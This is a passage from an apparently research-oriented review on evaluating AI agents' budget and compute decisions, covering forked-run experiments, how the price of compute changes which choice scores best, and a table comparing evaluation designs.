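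The researchers also tested whether better decisions cause better results by giving a coding agent advice about important decisions on 41 tasks. Its success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0% when all the advice was correct. The advice came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so it may have revealed part of the solution. But advice from a model trained on decisions from other tasks also raised the success rate, to 33.7%, although this model still chose between options taken from those earlier runs.

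Li and colleagues trained a coding agent on the differences between forked runs, which should help only if those differences contain useful information about decisions. With the same training time and hardware, this agent solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 36.7% for an agent trained only on final results. Skill at estimating costs seems to transfer less well. When Lin and colleagues trained models on one environment and tested them on another, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward.

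A stronger test would score agents' budget decisions on one set of machine-learning tasks, then check whether those scores predict the agents' results on another set better than their final results on the first set do. None of these studies did that.

### Who sets the price of compute?

Any measure that combines results with the resources used must weight one against the other, and the weight can change which decision counts as best. In the forked example, reinforcement learning averaged 54 points after four more hours and tuning averaged 51.5, while submitting immediately gave 50. With no deduction for time, reinforcement learning is best. With a deduction of 1.5 points per hour, reinforcement learning scores 48, tuning 45.5 and submitting 50, so the agent should have stopped. Reinforcement learning and submitting tie at a deduction of 1 point per hour.

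Researchers usually choose how much to deduct from an agent's score for the resources it uses. Liu and colleagues subtract cost and a penalty for irreversible errors from each result, using weights they chose for both. In one condition, Zhang and colleagues told agents that a correct answer earned 1 point and each tool call lost 0.05, so another search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. Ding and Feng score only the final recommendation, so running experiments within the year doesn't lower the score. The same agent could therefore look wasteful under one of these schemes and sensible under another.

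The person paying for a run is in the best position to set a price on time and compute, and should tell the agent that price before the run starts. A public benchmark has no single payer, so its designers could report rankings at several prices and list time, tokens and GPU-hours separately so that users can combine them themselves.

### What each design detects and misses

| Design | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
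|---|---|---|---|
| Spending records | A log of times, costs and scores | Unused or exhausted budgets, slow starts, long periods without progress | Whether another choice would have been better |
| Labelled decisions | Labelled histories of people and agents | Unusual habits, such as never returning to an old approach | Whether the habit suits the agent's own speed and budget |
| Replayed estimates | Finished runs and a question at each stage | Overoptimism and late recognition of failure | Whether the agent acts on its estimates |
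| Forked runs | Runs that can be copied, and often several times the original compute | How much a particular choice cost | Options nobody tried, and chances wasted by a weak agent under every option |
| Simulated research | A simulator or a table of results, and a sound method for comparison | Poor choice of experiments, and distance from the best known answer | Skills the simulation leaves out, such as debugging training code |
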